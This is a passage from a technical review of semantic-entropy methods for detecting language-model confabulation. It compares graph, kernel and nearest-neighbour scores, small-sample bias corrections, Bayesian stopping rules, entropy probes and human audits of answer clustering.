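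Liu proves that the entropy computed this way approaches the entropy of the true clusters as the number of texts grows. With clusters of similar size, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* texts. The order of the texts doesn't matter, but ten answers always take all 45 comparisons, and the program also has to estimate the number of clusters. The proof doesn't cover systematic errors. If a judge always separates "1998" from "1 October 1998", collecting more samples won't correct the error.

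### Why the question belongs in the comparison

"Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to "What is the capital of France?", so Kuhn et al. and Farquhar et al. both include the question in every comparison.

The question also affects which answers are equivalent. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2027) defines two answers as equivalent if, in every situation compatible with the question, each is true whenever the other is. "Edison" and "Thomas Edison" are equivalent as answers to "Who invented the phonograph?" but not to "Which member of the Edison family became governor of New Jersey?", because "Thomas Edison" is then a definite, wrong answer, while "Edison" doesn't identify which family member. A classifier given only the two names could not tell these cases apart.

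Including the question turns a short answer into a full claim, but it doesn't remove unrequested details. "In which year did the service launch? 1 October 1998" still includes a day and a month, so it is more specific than the same question answered with "1998".

### Answers that differ in detail

The strict test separates "1926" from "the 1920s", just as it separated the full date from the year in the BSkyB example, although both answers in each pair can be true. It treats these pairs the same way as "1926" and "1929", which can't both be true.

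It is arguably correct to treat "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers, because the extra detail is part of the meaning. If the service launched on 2 October 1998, the full date is false but the year is still true. A model may output the correct year with a fabricated day, and a detector that merges the two answers would hide the fabrication. This matters to someone who plans to copy the full date into a timeline.

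On the opposing view, only the fact asked for should count. Farquhar and colleagues consider the difference between the day and the year "probably irrelevant" for BSkyB, although they say that separating such answers would be right in some contexts. Entropy computed without clustering would not have produced a false alarm on that question, so the clustering caused it.

This second view can be made precise when the question fixes the level of detail. "In which year did the service launch?" divides the possible situations by year, and both answers place the launch in 1998. If every answer gives exactly one year, giving the same year is an equivalence relation, so the clusters don't depend on the order of the answers. "The 1990s" doesn't meet this condition because it covers ten years. "When did the service launch?" leaves the level of detail open, so somebody has to choose it.

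Whether to merge answers that differ in a detail should depend on which errors the detector is meant to find. If a benchmark accepts any answer with the right year, splitting answers by day adds noise to the score. But if every claim in the text matters, merging answers that give different days can hide an error.

The classifier often detects differences of this kind. Dong and colleagues sampled answers from eight open models and counted the questions for which at least one cluster entailed another without being entailed by it. On average, these made up 64% of the questions in TriviaQA and 93% in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. In some of these cases, the answers may mean the same thing and the classifier may have missed the entailment in one direction.

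### Logical Graph Uncertainty

Dong and colleagues propose a score, Logical Graph Uncertainty (LGU), that keeps these one-way entailments instead of treating them as plain disagreement. It has four steps:

1. Sort the answers into clusters by bidirectional entailment, as for semantic entropy.
2. Draw an arrow from a specific cluster to each more general cluster that it entails. For example, an arrow runs from "1926" to "the 1920s". Clusters that no arrow points to are called roots, and they are the most specific answers in the sample.
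3. Give each root its own probability plus the probabilities of all the clusters it entails. Rescale the totals so that they add up to 1, and compute their entropy.
4. Increase the score if the roots contradict each other.

If $p_j$ is the probability of cluster *j*, and $\text{Reach}(r_i)$ contains root $r_i$ and every cluster it entails, then

$$p'(r_i)=\sum_{j\in\text{Reach}(r_i)}p_j,\qquad p(r_i)=\frac{p'(r_i)}{\sum_k p'(r_k)}$$

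$$\text{LGU}=(1+\text{InS})\left(-\sum_i p(r_i)\ln p(r_i)\right)$$

InS, the incompatibility score, is the share of root pairs that contradict each other. It ranges from 0 to 1, so it can at most double the score it modifies. Two answers count as incompatible if the entailment model labels them contradictory in either direction.

Suppose six of ten samples give "the 1920s" and four give "1926". Semantic entropy is 0.67, but the LGU score is 0 because LGU has only one root, "1926", which receives all the probability.

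Now suppose four samples give "the 1920s", four give "1926" and two give "1929". Semantic entropy is 1.05. LGU assigns 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 to "1926" and 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 to "1929". Dividing by the total of 1.4 gives probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43, whose entropy is 0.68. The two years contradict each other, so the incompatibility score is 1 and the final score is 1.37. LGU therefore ignores a difference in detail when there is only one specific answer, and raises the score when two specific answers conflict.

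Dong and colleagues multiply the entropy by the penalty instead of adding the two, so that the penalty doesn't create uncertainty when all the probability is on one root. Multiplying also widens the scale. On a question about how often Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics, the samples ranged from "twice", which is correct, to "Ten times". Semantic entropy was 2.26 and LGU was 3.42. The higher number isn't evidence of better detection, because with ten answers semantic entropy can't exceed 2.30, while LGU can reach 4.61.

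### Checks of the classifier and gains in accuracy

The entailment arrows are useful only if the classifier's predictions are logically consistent. Dong and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa trained on MNLI. In the 4,863 chains where the model predicted that A entails B and B entails C, it also predicted that A entails C 97.0% of the time. In the 5,339 pairs where it predicted that A contradicts B, it also predicted that B contradicts A 92.8% of the time.

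These tests measure whether the classifier's labels are consistent. A classifier that labelled every pair as entailment would pass the first test perfectly and be useless, so human judges are needed to check whether individual labels are right. The results do suggest that the assumption behind the graph usually holds. The first result also supports ordinary clustering, which needs such chains to hold in both directions.

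The models in the main experiment ranged from Falcon and Llama 2, both from 2023, to Qwen3-32B from 2025. Dong and colleagues tested them on TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and Natural Questions (real search queries). The largest gain in AUROC over semantic entropy was 7.1 points, from 0.681 to 0.752, for Falcon-7b-instruct on Natural Questions. The 95% intervals, about ±0.05 each, overlap slightly. Because both methods scored the same questions, a direct test of the difference could be more decisive than comparing the intervals.

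They also measured how accurate the remaining answers are as a system refuses more of the most uncertain questions. The area under the curve of accuracy against refusal rate rose by up to 3.5 points, again for Falcon-7b-instruct, this time on SQuAD. Across combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC gain tended to be larger where more questions had one-way entailments, with a correlation of 0.57.

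The paper's claim that LGU never does worse than semantic entropy is too strong, because LGU scores slightly lower in four of the 32 combinations it reports. The largest difference is a drop in AUROC from 0.866 to 0.862 for Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA. All four differences are well within the margin of error, so the data are still compatible with LGU being at least as good as semantic entropy.

Part of the gain may come from repairing wrong splits. A model answered a question about Cassandra with "Apollo", "the greek God Apollo" and "the god of prophecy, apollo". All three name the same god, but semantic entropy was 0.17, while LGU was 0. If the classifier finds entailment in only one direction between two equivalent answers, ordinary clustering separates them, but an arrow still connects them. Repairing such splits helps detection, but it isn't evidence that the answers differed in specificity.

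### Does a vague answer support a specific one?

LGU gives the full probability of a vague answer to every specific answer that entails it. Dong and colleagues call the total the "evidential support" for the specific answer. But "1926" entails "the 1920s", not the reverse, because knowing the decade doesn't tell us the year. A sampled answer of "the 1920s" does make 1926 more likely by ruling out other decades, but it does the same for 1921 and 1927. LGU gives those years no support if they don't appear among the sampled answers.

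The assumption matters most when specific answers are rare:

| Ten samples | Semantic entropy | LGU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × "1926" | 0 | 0 |
| 9 × "the 1920s", 1 × "1926" | 0.33 | 0 |
| 8 × "the 1920s", 1 × "1926", 1 × "1929" | 0.64 | 1.39 |

A score of 0 is reasonable in the first row. In the second, the model may have learned only the decade and guessed the year in one sample, in which case "1926" has perhaps a one in ten chance of being right. LGU still gives a score of 0, just as it does when every sample contains "1926". Dong and colleagues prove that the score is 0 whenever there is exactly one root, however improbable that root is. A user shown "1926" would get no warning.

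In the third row, one more guess moves the score from 0 to 1.39, the maximum for two roots. "1926" and "1929" each receive the full 0.8 from the vague answers, so their probabilities end up equal. The same levelling occurs in the earlier, less extreme example, where "1926" has four samples and "1929" has two. The specific answers alone have an entropy of 0.64. Giving both the full probability of "the 1920s" raises the entropy to 0.68 before the penalty, whereas dividing that probability 2 to 1 between them would have left it at 0.64.

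The experiments offer some evidence on whether passing the probability on is useful. Dong and colleagues also tested a version that computes entropy over the roots alone and ignores the vague answers, and another that passes on probability but has no penalty for contradictions. The table gives the AUROC in four of the 32 combinations:

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Roots alone | Probability passed on | With penalty (LGU) |
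|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7b-instruct, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.721 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| Falcon-7b-instruct, BioASQ | 0.678 | 0.716 | 0.710 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-32B, Natural Questions | 0.748 | 0.784 | 0.782 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA | 0.866 | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

In the first three rows, most of the improvement comes from leaving out the vague answers. Passing their probability on to the specific answers helps in one of those rows and slightly hurts in the other two. On TriviaQA, leaving out the vague answers lowers the AUROC, and passing on their probability recovers most of the loss. All these changes are small compared with the margins of error, so the evidence for treating vague answers as support for specific ones remains weak.

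### Scores without hard clusters

LGU still starts from yes-or-no judgments. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that a language model judging equivalence can instead return a graded score. A program can then treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as partly similar. The relation doesn't need to be transitive, because the program doesn't have to assign each answer to a cluster.

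Kernel Language Entropy (KLE) puts the similarities in a table, or matrix, *K*, with one row and one column per answer or cluster. The matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and its diagonal entries add up to 1. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ therefore also add up to 1, and the method computes their entropy as if they were probabilities:

$$\text{KLE}=-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i$$

In a simple version with two answers of similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Identical answers give an entropy of 0 and unrelated answers give 0.69, the same values as for one cluster and two equal clusters, respectively. A similarity of 0.5 gives 0.56. The published method builds *K* with heat and Matérn kernels.

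Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (SNNE), which Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, introduced, uses the similarities directly:

$$\text{SNNE}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\left(\frac{f(a_i,a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $f(a_i,a_j)$ is the similarity of two answers, and τ controls how much weight the closest matches get. An answer similar to many others has a large inner sum, which lowers the uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues chose this form because it is less sensitive to an odd answer than a plain average of similarities is.

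Both methods give the same result for the three dates in any order. Suppose "1998" has a similarity of 0.5 to each full date, the two full dates have a similarity of 0 to each other, and every answer has a similarity of 1 to itself. With the simple version of KLE, and with τ = 1 for SNNE, the scores are:

| Three answers | KLE | SNNE |
|---|---|---|
| identical | 0 | −2.10 |
| "1998" and the two full dates | 0.91 | −1.72 |
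| unrelated | 1.10 | −1.55 |

SNNE can be negative, which doesn't matter when the score is only used to rank questions. In both columns, the three dates fall between full agreement and no agreement.

Discrete semantic entropy is a special case of SNNE. If the exponential term equals 1/*n* for answers in the same cluster and 0 for all others, the inner sum is the cluster's share of the samples. For clusters of six, three and one, SNNE then gives 0.90, the same as discrete semantic entropy. With graded similarities, SNNE can also distinguish between questions on which every answer forms its own cluster, whereas discrete semantic entropy gives them all the same score, ln *n*.

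This happens more often as answers get longer. For Llama-3.1-8B (2024), Nguyen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of clusters on SQuAD. SNNE's AUROC on these answers was 0.07 higher than semantic entropy's, and its advantage was greatest when there were many clusters.

The evidence on KLE is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues found that KLE with a heat kernel did worse on average than discrete semantic entropy for Llama-3.1-8B, but Dong and colleagues found that it did better on all four of their datasets for the closely related Llama-3-8B. Among methods that use only the text of the answers, Dong and colleagues also found that KLE with a heat kernel had a higher AUROC than LGU in 29 of 32 combinations. These rankings give little reason to prefer explicit arrows over graded similarity when token probabilities are unavailable.

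LGU was often better calibrated. For Falcon-7b on TriviaQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.070 for LGU and 0.183 for KLE. But Dong and colleagues converted the scores to confidence using the highest and lowest scores in each test set. A user with a single question would have to take those limits from earlier data.

Graded methods also depend on what their similarity score measures. SNNE can use ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. "BSkyB's digital service was launched on 1 October 1998" and the same sentence with "5 March 1998" share seven of their nine words, for a score of 0.78. The first sentence and the short answer "1 October 1998" score only 0.50, although they agree. Entailment probabilities avoid this mistake if the classifier is right, but a score based on entailment alone can be equally low for answers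 that contradict each other and answers that report different facts.

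## Statistical analysis: what a small number of samples can reveal

The scores described so far depend on which answers were sampled. Five or ten runs can miss much of the variation that a user would see over hundreds, and even a perfect comparison step can't cluster an answer that was never generated.

Suppose a model gives a particular answer 10% of the time. The chance that the answer never appears in n samples is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 59% for five samples, 35% for ten, and 12% for twenty. A 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once requires 29 samples, or 299 if the model gives it only 1% of the time.

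### Why counting understates disagreement

If the model's only other answer has a probability of 90%, the true entropy is 0.33 nats. The counting formula gives different results depending on how often the rarer answer appears among ten samples:

| Appearances of the rarer answer | Chance | Counted entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3 or more | 7% | about 0.62 on average |

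The entropy estimate averages 0.27, almost a fifth too low. The rarer answer's share of the samples is correct on average, but entropy rises steeply at first and then flattens as that share grows. One appearance too few therefore lowers the estimate by 0.33, whereas one too many raises it by only 0.18.

The same reasoning gives a general estimate of the bias. The observed share of a meaning with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over repeated sets of *n* samples. The curvature (second derivative) of −*p* ln *p* is −1/*p*. Half the product of the two is the average error for that meaning, −(1 − *p*)/(2*n*). Adding this up over *K* meanings gives

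$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H]-H\approx-\frac{K-1}{2n}$$

For two meanings and ten samples, the estimated shortfall in entropy is 0.05 nats, close to the exact 0.06. The estimate doubles with five samples, so scores from different numbers of samples aren't directly comparable. The approximation is poor when many meanings are rare. For example, with ten samples from fifty equally likely meanings, the score can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30, although the true entropy is 3.91.

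Rare meanings also add entropy out of proportion to their probability. One meaning with a probability of 5% adds 0.15 nats, but fifty meanings that share that 5% equally add 0.35 in total. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) illustrates this with 1,000 draws from a distribution with 1,000 possible outcomes. Only 141 outcomes appeared. The other 859 had a combined probability of less than 5%, yet their absence caused most of the shortfall in the entropy estimate.

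McCabe and colleagues measured the problem on five open models from 2024 and 2025, with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true entropy of a model's answers, so they used the likelihood-based score from 100 samples in its place. The counting score from ten samples was too low on average. On BioASQ, its root-mean-square error was 1.3 to 1.4 nats, depending on the model. The likelihood-based score from ten samples was too low by about as much, because it also leaves out meanings that don't appear in the samples.

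This matters most to someone who uses a fixed threshold, because a shortfall of the same proportion on every question would not change the AUROC.

### Inferring unseen meanings from those seen once

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch some animals and want to know how many species they missed. The Good–Turing method uses the species caught exactly once. With ten sampled answers, the share whose meaning appears only once estimates the probability that the next answer will have a new meaning. This is because any one answer can be treated as the next sample after the other nine, and its meaning would be new only if none of them shared it.

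For clusters of six, three and one, one answer in ten stands alone, so unseen meanings have an estimated probability of 10%. McCabe and colleagues convert this into an estimate of the total number of meanings, which they call the semantic alphabet size. With *k* observed meanings, of which $f_1$ appear once,

$$\widehat{|S|}_{GT}=\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

Here the estimate is 3 × 10/9, or about 3.3 meanings. Unseen meanings are usually rarer than observed ones, but the conversion treats them as about equally common. In the simulation with 1,000 outcomes, even the correct missing probability would give an estimate of only 148.

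The formula also divides by zero when all the answers differ, and it adds nothing when no meaning appears exactly once. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with the "soft" number of meanings, which uses graded entailment probabilities. Their hybrid estimate is the larger of the two numbers, or the soft number alone if every answer differs.

They then correct the entropy in two steps. First, they multiply each observed share by *k* divided by the estimated number of meanings, which leaves some probability for unseen ones. Second, they divide each meaning's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a meaning of that probability would appear in the sample. This gives extra weight to the rare meanings that appeared, to account for similarly rare ones that didn't. If the hybrid estimate is 3.3, the entropy for clusters of six, three and one rises from 0.90 to 1.06.

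The corrected entropy had a smaller mean squared error than the counting formula in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On BioASQ, the error fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. On three questions, the corrected estimate was about ten times the reference value because a very rare answer had appeared among the first ten samples.

To compare error detection, McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 scores by simulated head-to-head comparisons of AUROC:

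| Score | 95% interval for its rank |
|---|---|
| Soft number of meanings | 1–3 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 1–3 |
| Hybrid number of meanings | 1–4 |
| Entropy of wordings, without clustering | 3–4 |
| Entropy with the hybrid correction | 4–5 |
| Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy | 6 |
| Five others, including both standard versions of semantic entropy | 7–11 |

The Good–Turing number of meanings ranked in the bottom five, and the soft number did at least as well alone as in the hybrid. The hybrid's advantage in detecting errors therefore probably comes more from its graded entailment probabilities than from its allowance for unseen meanings. Entropy without any clustering also outranked standard semantic entropy in this test.

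A correction based on meanings seen only once is sensitive to wrong splits between equivalent answers, because these splits often create such meanings. Suppose ten answers are equivalent but the classifier separates one of them. The counting formula then gives 0.33 nats instead of 0, and the Good–Turing correction raises this to 0.53. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that wrong splits can make the final score too high. They take the clusters as given, although these don't fully match a human annotator's.

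Correcting the bias can also make the estimate noisier. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) compared correction methods by drawing ten samples from each of 72 artificial distributions, 1,000 times each. The older corrections with the least bias tended to vary most from one set of samples to the next. The paper also proposes a new method, which looks for a value of the missing probability that equals the amount ten samples would be expected to miss if that value were correct. This method had the lowest average error of those compared whenever there were more possible meanings than samples. On language model answers, a variant of it had the third-highest overall AUROC, behind another entropy-based method and one that does not use entropy.

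### When the comparisons are unreliable

The corrections above assume that the clusters are right. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments*, analyse a judge that is only slightly better than guessing. The judge calls two answers equivalent with probability *q* + Δ if their meanings match and *q* if they differ. When Δ is small enough, a program can't reliably sort individual answers, but it can still estimate the entropy by averaging over many groups of answers.

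How quickly the estimate improves depends on how many meanings may be rare. With up to five meanings, the squared error of the best method shrinks like 1/*N* if none can be rare, but like 1/*N*^(1/4) if four can be, where *N* = *n*⁵Δ⁸. Halving the squared error requires doubling *N* in the first case and multiplying it by 16 in the second. These results describe large samples, so a user can't use them to predict the error from ten answers. They also assume that *q* and Δ are known and that the judge's errors on different pairs are independent, which isn't true of a judge that always treats a year and a full date as different meanings.

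### A Bayesian estimate and a rule for stopping

The counting formula gives a score of 0 whether two samples agree or ten do. A Bayesian estimate can distinguish the two cases. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) start from a range of possible distributions over meanings and give more weight to those that fit the samples.

If there are *K* possible meanings and meaning *j* has appeared $c_j$ times in *N* samples, they describe the probabilities of the meanings with a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α + $c_j$. The number α works like a few imaginary sightings of every meaning, so a meaning that hasn't appeared still has some probability. The average entropy over all these possible distributions is

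$$\mathbb{E}[h]=\psi(1+K\alpha+N)-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha+c_j}{K\alpha+N}\,\psi(\alpha+c_j+1)$$

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. With two possible meanings and α = 1, the estimate is 0.46 nats after two matching answers and 0.25 after ten.

The number of possible meanings is rarely known, so Ciosek and colleagues learn how often each count occurs from a separate set of 200 questions, with 100 sampled answers each. They then average the estimate over the counts still possible given the meanings observed so far. This step needs no reference answers, but the learned frequencies may not hold for other kinds of questions.

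Estimates can also use the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers. A meaning must be at least as probable as all its distinct sampled wordings combined. If the model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.95, all other meanings share at most 0.05. With two possible meanings, a single sample therefore limits the entropy to at most 0.20 nats. For long answers, the constraint rules out very little because each exact wording has a tiny probability.

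The method also determines when to stop sampling. After each answer, the program recalculates the estimated entropy and its variance, a measure of how widely the plausible entropy values are spread. It stops once the variance falls below a chosen limit. Easy questions therefore tend to need few samples, leaving more samples for hard ones.

Ciosek and colleagues tested this on two Llama models from 2023 and 2024 and a Mistral model from 2025, using four datasets. On average, the method matched the AUROC of earlier semantic entropy estimators with 41% fewer samples, or about six where they needed ten. With a fixed number of samples per question, its advantage over counting was largest when there were very few:

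| Samples per question | Llama 3.2, TriviaQA: Bayesian | Counting | Mistral, Natural Questions: Bayesian | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.635 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.768 | 0.699 | 0.705 | 0.647 |
| 5 | 0.792 | 0.775 | 0.780 | 0.762 |
| 6 | 0.795 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.763 |

With one sample, counting clusters does no better than chance because a single answer always forms one cluster. For Mistral, the Bayesian method needed about three samples to outperform two simpler scores, one based on the answer's likelihood and the other on asking the model whether its answer was true.

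### How many samples are enough?

A few samples give most of the benefit for ranking answers by risk. In the table above, going from two samples to five raises the AUROC of counting by 0.076 for Llama and 0.115 for Mistral, while the sixth sample adds less than 0.01.

SelfCheckGPT also found that each additional sample helped less than the one before, based on a comparison of its scores with human ratings of 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3. The version that counts words needed the most samples before its results levelled off. With ChatGPT as the judge, the correlation with human ratings was 76.5 out of 100 for four samples and 78.3 for twenty. Replacing GPT-3 with ChatGPT as the judge at four samples added 3.4 points, more than the 1.8 points gained from 16 extra samples. These models date from 2022 and 2023, and the gap between two current judges could be smaller.

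Estimating the entropy itself takes more samples. McCabe and colleagues found that the first ten samples usually contributed the most information about the distribution of meanings, especially on datasets whose questions can have several correct answers. The gain from each further group of ten was small well before the hundredth sample. If a question has many acceptable answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven, even an accurate entropy estimate is a poor sign of error, because the sampled answers can all be different and correct.

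### Temperature and restricted sampling

Temperature changes the sampling distribution, so it affects how many samples are needed. Suppose two answers differ in one token, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the rarer token's probability falls to 1.2%, and the chance that ten samples all miss it rises from 35% to 88%. At 1.5, its probability is 19% and the chance of missing it is 13%. But higher temperatures also produce more answers that the model would rarely give in normal use.

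Some sampling settings remove rare answers altogether. Farquhar and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. If one token has a probability of 92%, it is the only one that can be chosen at that step, and drawing more samples won't reveal the alternatives. McCabe and colleagues sampled without such a limit, so the two sets of entropies aren't directly comparable, even at the same temperature.

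There is little evidence for one best temperature. The experiment that favoured 0.5 used models from 2022. Ciosek and colleagues used 1 to match earlier work and did not tune it, because generating the answers was expensive.

### Predicting the score from one generation

Another way to save computation is to avoid repeated sampling once a detector is in use. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from one hidden state whether semantic entropy would be high or low.

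For each training question, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely token and saved a hidden state. They then drew ten more answers at temperature 1, clustered them and calculated the discrete semantic entropy. They divided these scores into high and low at the threshold that made the scores within each group as similar as possible. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each number in the hidden state a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability that the entropy is high.

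On new questions from the same datasets, the probes predicted the high or low label with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer. They worked almost as well on the hidden state just before the answer began, so a system could decline a question without generating anything. Some of the highest results were on BioASQ, which contains many yes-or-no questions. These questions allow few meanings, so a probe can do well just by detecting them.

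Another experiment suggests that the probes detect more than the type of question. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, TriviaQA questions with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy also fell, although the probe had not been trained on such passages.

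Kossen and colleagues also compared these entropy probes with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. Both detected wrong answers about equally well on familiar datasets. On datasets left out of training, the entropy probes' AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher on average, depending on the model and answer length. The entropy probes still did worse than semantic entropy from ten samples.

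The probes inherit errors from their training labels, which came from ten samples clustered by DeBERTa or GPT-3.5. Random errors may largely average out over many questions, but consistent ones don't. If the classifier regularly puts years and full dates in separate clusters, a probe can learn to predict high entropy for questions about dates. If a model repeats the same misconception in all ten samples, the label is "low", and the probe learns to treat that misconception as a sign of certainty. Estimating entropy by counting the samples in each cluster also biases the scores downward, but this probably does less harm, because the threshold between high and low comes from the same biased scores.

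Each model needs its own probe, and training one requires access to the model's hidden states. Users of a commercial service that returns only text can't train a probe, but they can still compare repeated answers.

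## Human audits of automatic same-meaning judgements

Corrections for small samples take the clusters as given, so they can't fix a cluster that contains answers that don't belong in it. To find out how often that happens, someone has to read the answers and decide which ones mean the same thing. Few researchers have done this. They usually checked a few hundred items at most, and their figures measure different things.

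### Checking individual judgements

Kuhn and colleagues checked their DeBERTa classifier by hand when they introduced semantic entropy. They took answers from a 13-billion-parameter OPT model, released in 2022, and labelled whether the answers meant the same thing in 300 cases each from TriviaQA and CoQA. In CoQA, a model answers a series of questions about a passage. The classifier matched the hand labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA. For CoQA, the main text gives 95.5% and the appendix 95.3%. The appendix is probably right, because 286 matches out of 300 is 95.3%, and no whole number of matches gives 95.5%.

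With 300 cases, the TriviaQA figure has a margin of error of about 89% to 95%. More importantly, the paper doesn't report how many of the 300 cases were equivalent. If nine of ten answers to a question mean the same thing, 36 of the 45 pairs match, so a program that called every pair equivalent would be right 80% of the time. The paper also doesn't separate wrong splits from wrong merges.

The accuracy also depends on the text being judged. Kuhn and colleagues checked another 100 judgements on answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5, many of which were nonsensical, and found only 61% right.

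### Checking whole clusterings

McCabe and colleagues compared complete automatic clusterings of answers with a person's. They had GPT-4-turbo write questions that each have several right answers, and kept 131 as a dataset called POTATO. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning.

Three kinds of program then sorted the same answers. The first prompted GPT-4o-mini to check entailment in both directions. The second made the same check with a DeBERTa classifier that saw the answers without the question. The third used a model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and grouped answers whose embeddings lay within a chosen distance, or radius, of each other.

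McCabe and colleagues scored each program in three ways:

- **Pairwise agreement** is the share of all pairs that the person and the program treat alike, either both putting the two answers together or both keeping them apart.
- **The Fowlkes–Mallows index** considers only pairs that share a cluster. Precision is the share of the program's pairs that the person also put together, and recall is the share of the person's pairs that the program found. The index is the square root of precision times recall.
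- **Normalised mutual information** measures how far knowing an answer's cluster in one sorting helps to predict its cluster in the other. In its usual form, it is twice the information the two sortings share, divided by the sum of their entropies.

Suppose a person sorts ten answers into clusters of six, three and one. The table scores three possible results from a program:

| Program's clusters | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
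|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 (identical) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 3, 1 (the six split in half) | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| all ten together | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0 |

Putting everything in one cluster still earns 0.63 on the Fowlkes–Mallows index, because recall is perfect. Mutual information gives it nothing, since a single cluster can't distinguish any of the answers. But mutual information isn't a useful measure when the person sees only one meaning, so the results below cover the questions with more than one:

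| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The widest radius evidently merges too much. Its Fowlkes–Mallows index is still fairly high, but its mutual information drops sharply, as in the example that puts everything in one group. The first four rows are too close to rank, because a different row scores best on each measure, the averages have no margins of error, and the labels reflect one person's judgement. McCabe and colleagues used the classifier in their other experiments because it was cheaper and did about as well as the prompted model.

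### Two audits from 2026

In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) audited clusters of answers made by a large DeBERTa classifier. They drew 100 questions at random from Natural Questions and generated ten answers to each with Llama-3.1-8B. They then used Claude 4.5 to judge whether every cluster held only equivalent answers and whether different clusters had different meanings, and reviewed its judgements by hand.

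They report a clustering accuracy of 94%, which probably means 94 of the 100 questions, although they don't define the unit. Most of the errors were wrong splits between refusals, where answers that began with something like "I am not sure, but..." went into separate clusters even though they all conveyed the same lack of information. Such splits matter little if the aim is to find questions that the model can't answer, but they matter more if a high score is meant to indicate confabulation, because a model that declines ten times in different words has made nothing up.

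The order of the two checks matters because people who see a verdict first may let its mistakes pass. Lamb and colleagues don't report how many of Claude's verdicts they overturned. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) miscites their figure as evidence that clustering by a prompted language model is reliable, when DeBERTa made those clusters and Claude only checked them.

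Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, looked for wrong merges among answers from eight open models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The 297,463 pairs of answers were too many to run through the usual large DeBERTa model on the available hardware, so Chejarla used a small one, which merged 9,812 pairs. A single rater labelled a random 200 of these and found 175 acceptable, such as "yale" and "yale university", 9 debatable and 16 clearly wrong.

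The 16 wrong merges amount to an error rate of 8%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 13%. Ten of them joined short, distinct names from TriviaQA, including "bagpuss" with "casper" and "kiwano" with "kiwi". Chejarla expects a larger classifier to avoid most of them but did not test this.

### From pairs to clusters

A classifier that is right about most pairs can still get many clusterings wrong. The greedy procedure needs nine comparisons for ten equivalent answers. Suppose each has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent. The chance that all nine are right is

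$$0.95^9\approx 0.63$$

More than a third of these questions would have at least one wrong split. At the 92.7% accuracy Kuhn and colleagues measured on TriviaQA, the chance of a perfect clustering is 51%. To get 95% of the clusterings right, the classifier would need to judge about 99.4% of pairs correctly.

The chance of a perfect result falls further when a question needs more comparisons. Clusters of six, three and one need 12 to 22 comparisons, so at 95% accuracy per pair the chance is between 54% and 32%. It also depends on whether the 95% applies to the verdict on a pair or to each direction of entailment. If it applies to each direction, nine equivalent pairs need 18 correct entailment judgements, and the chance of getting them all right is about 40% (0.95¹⁸).

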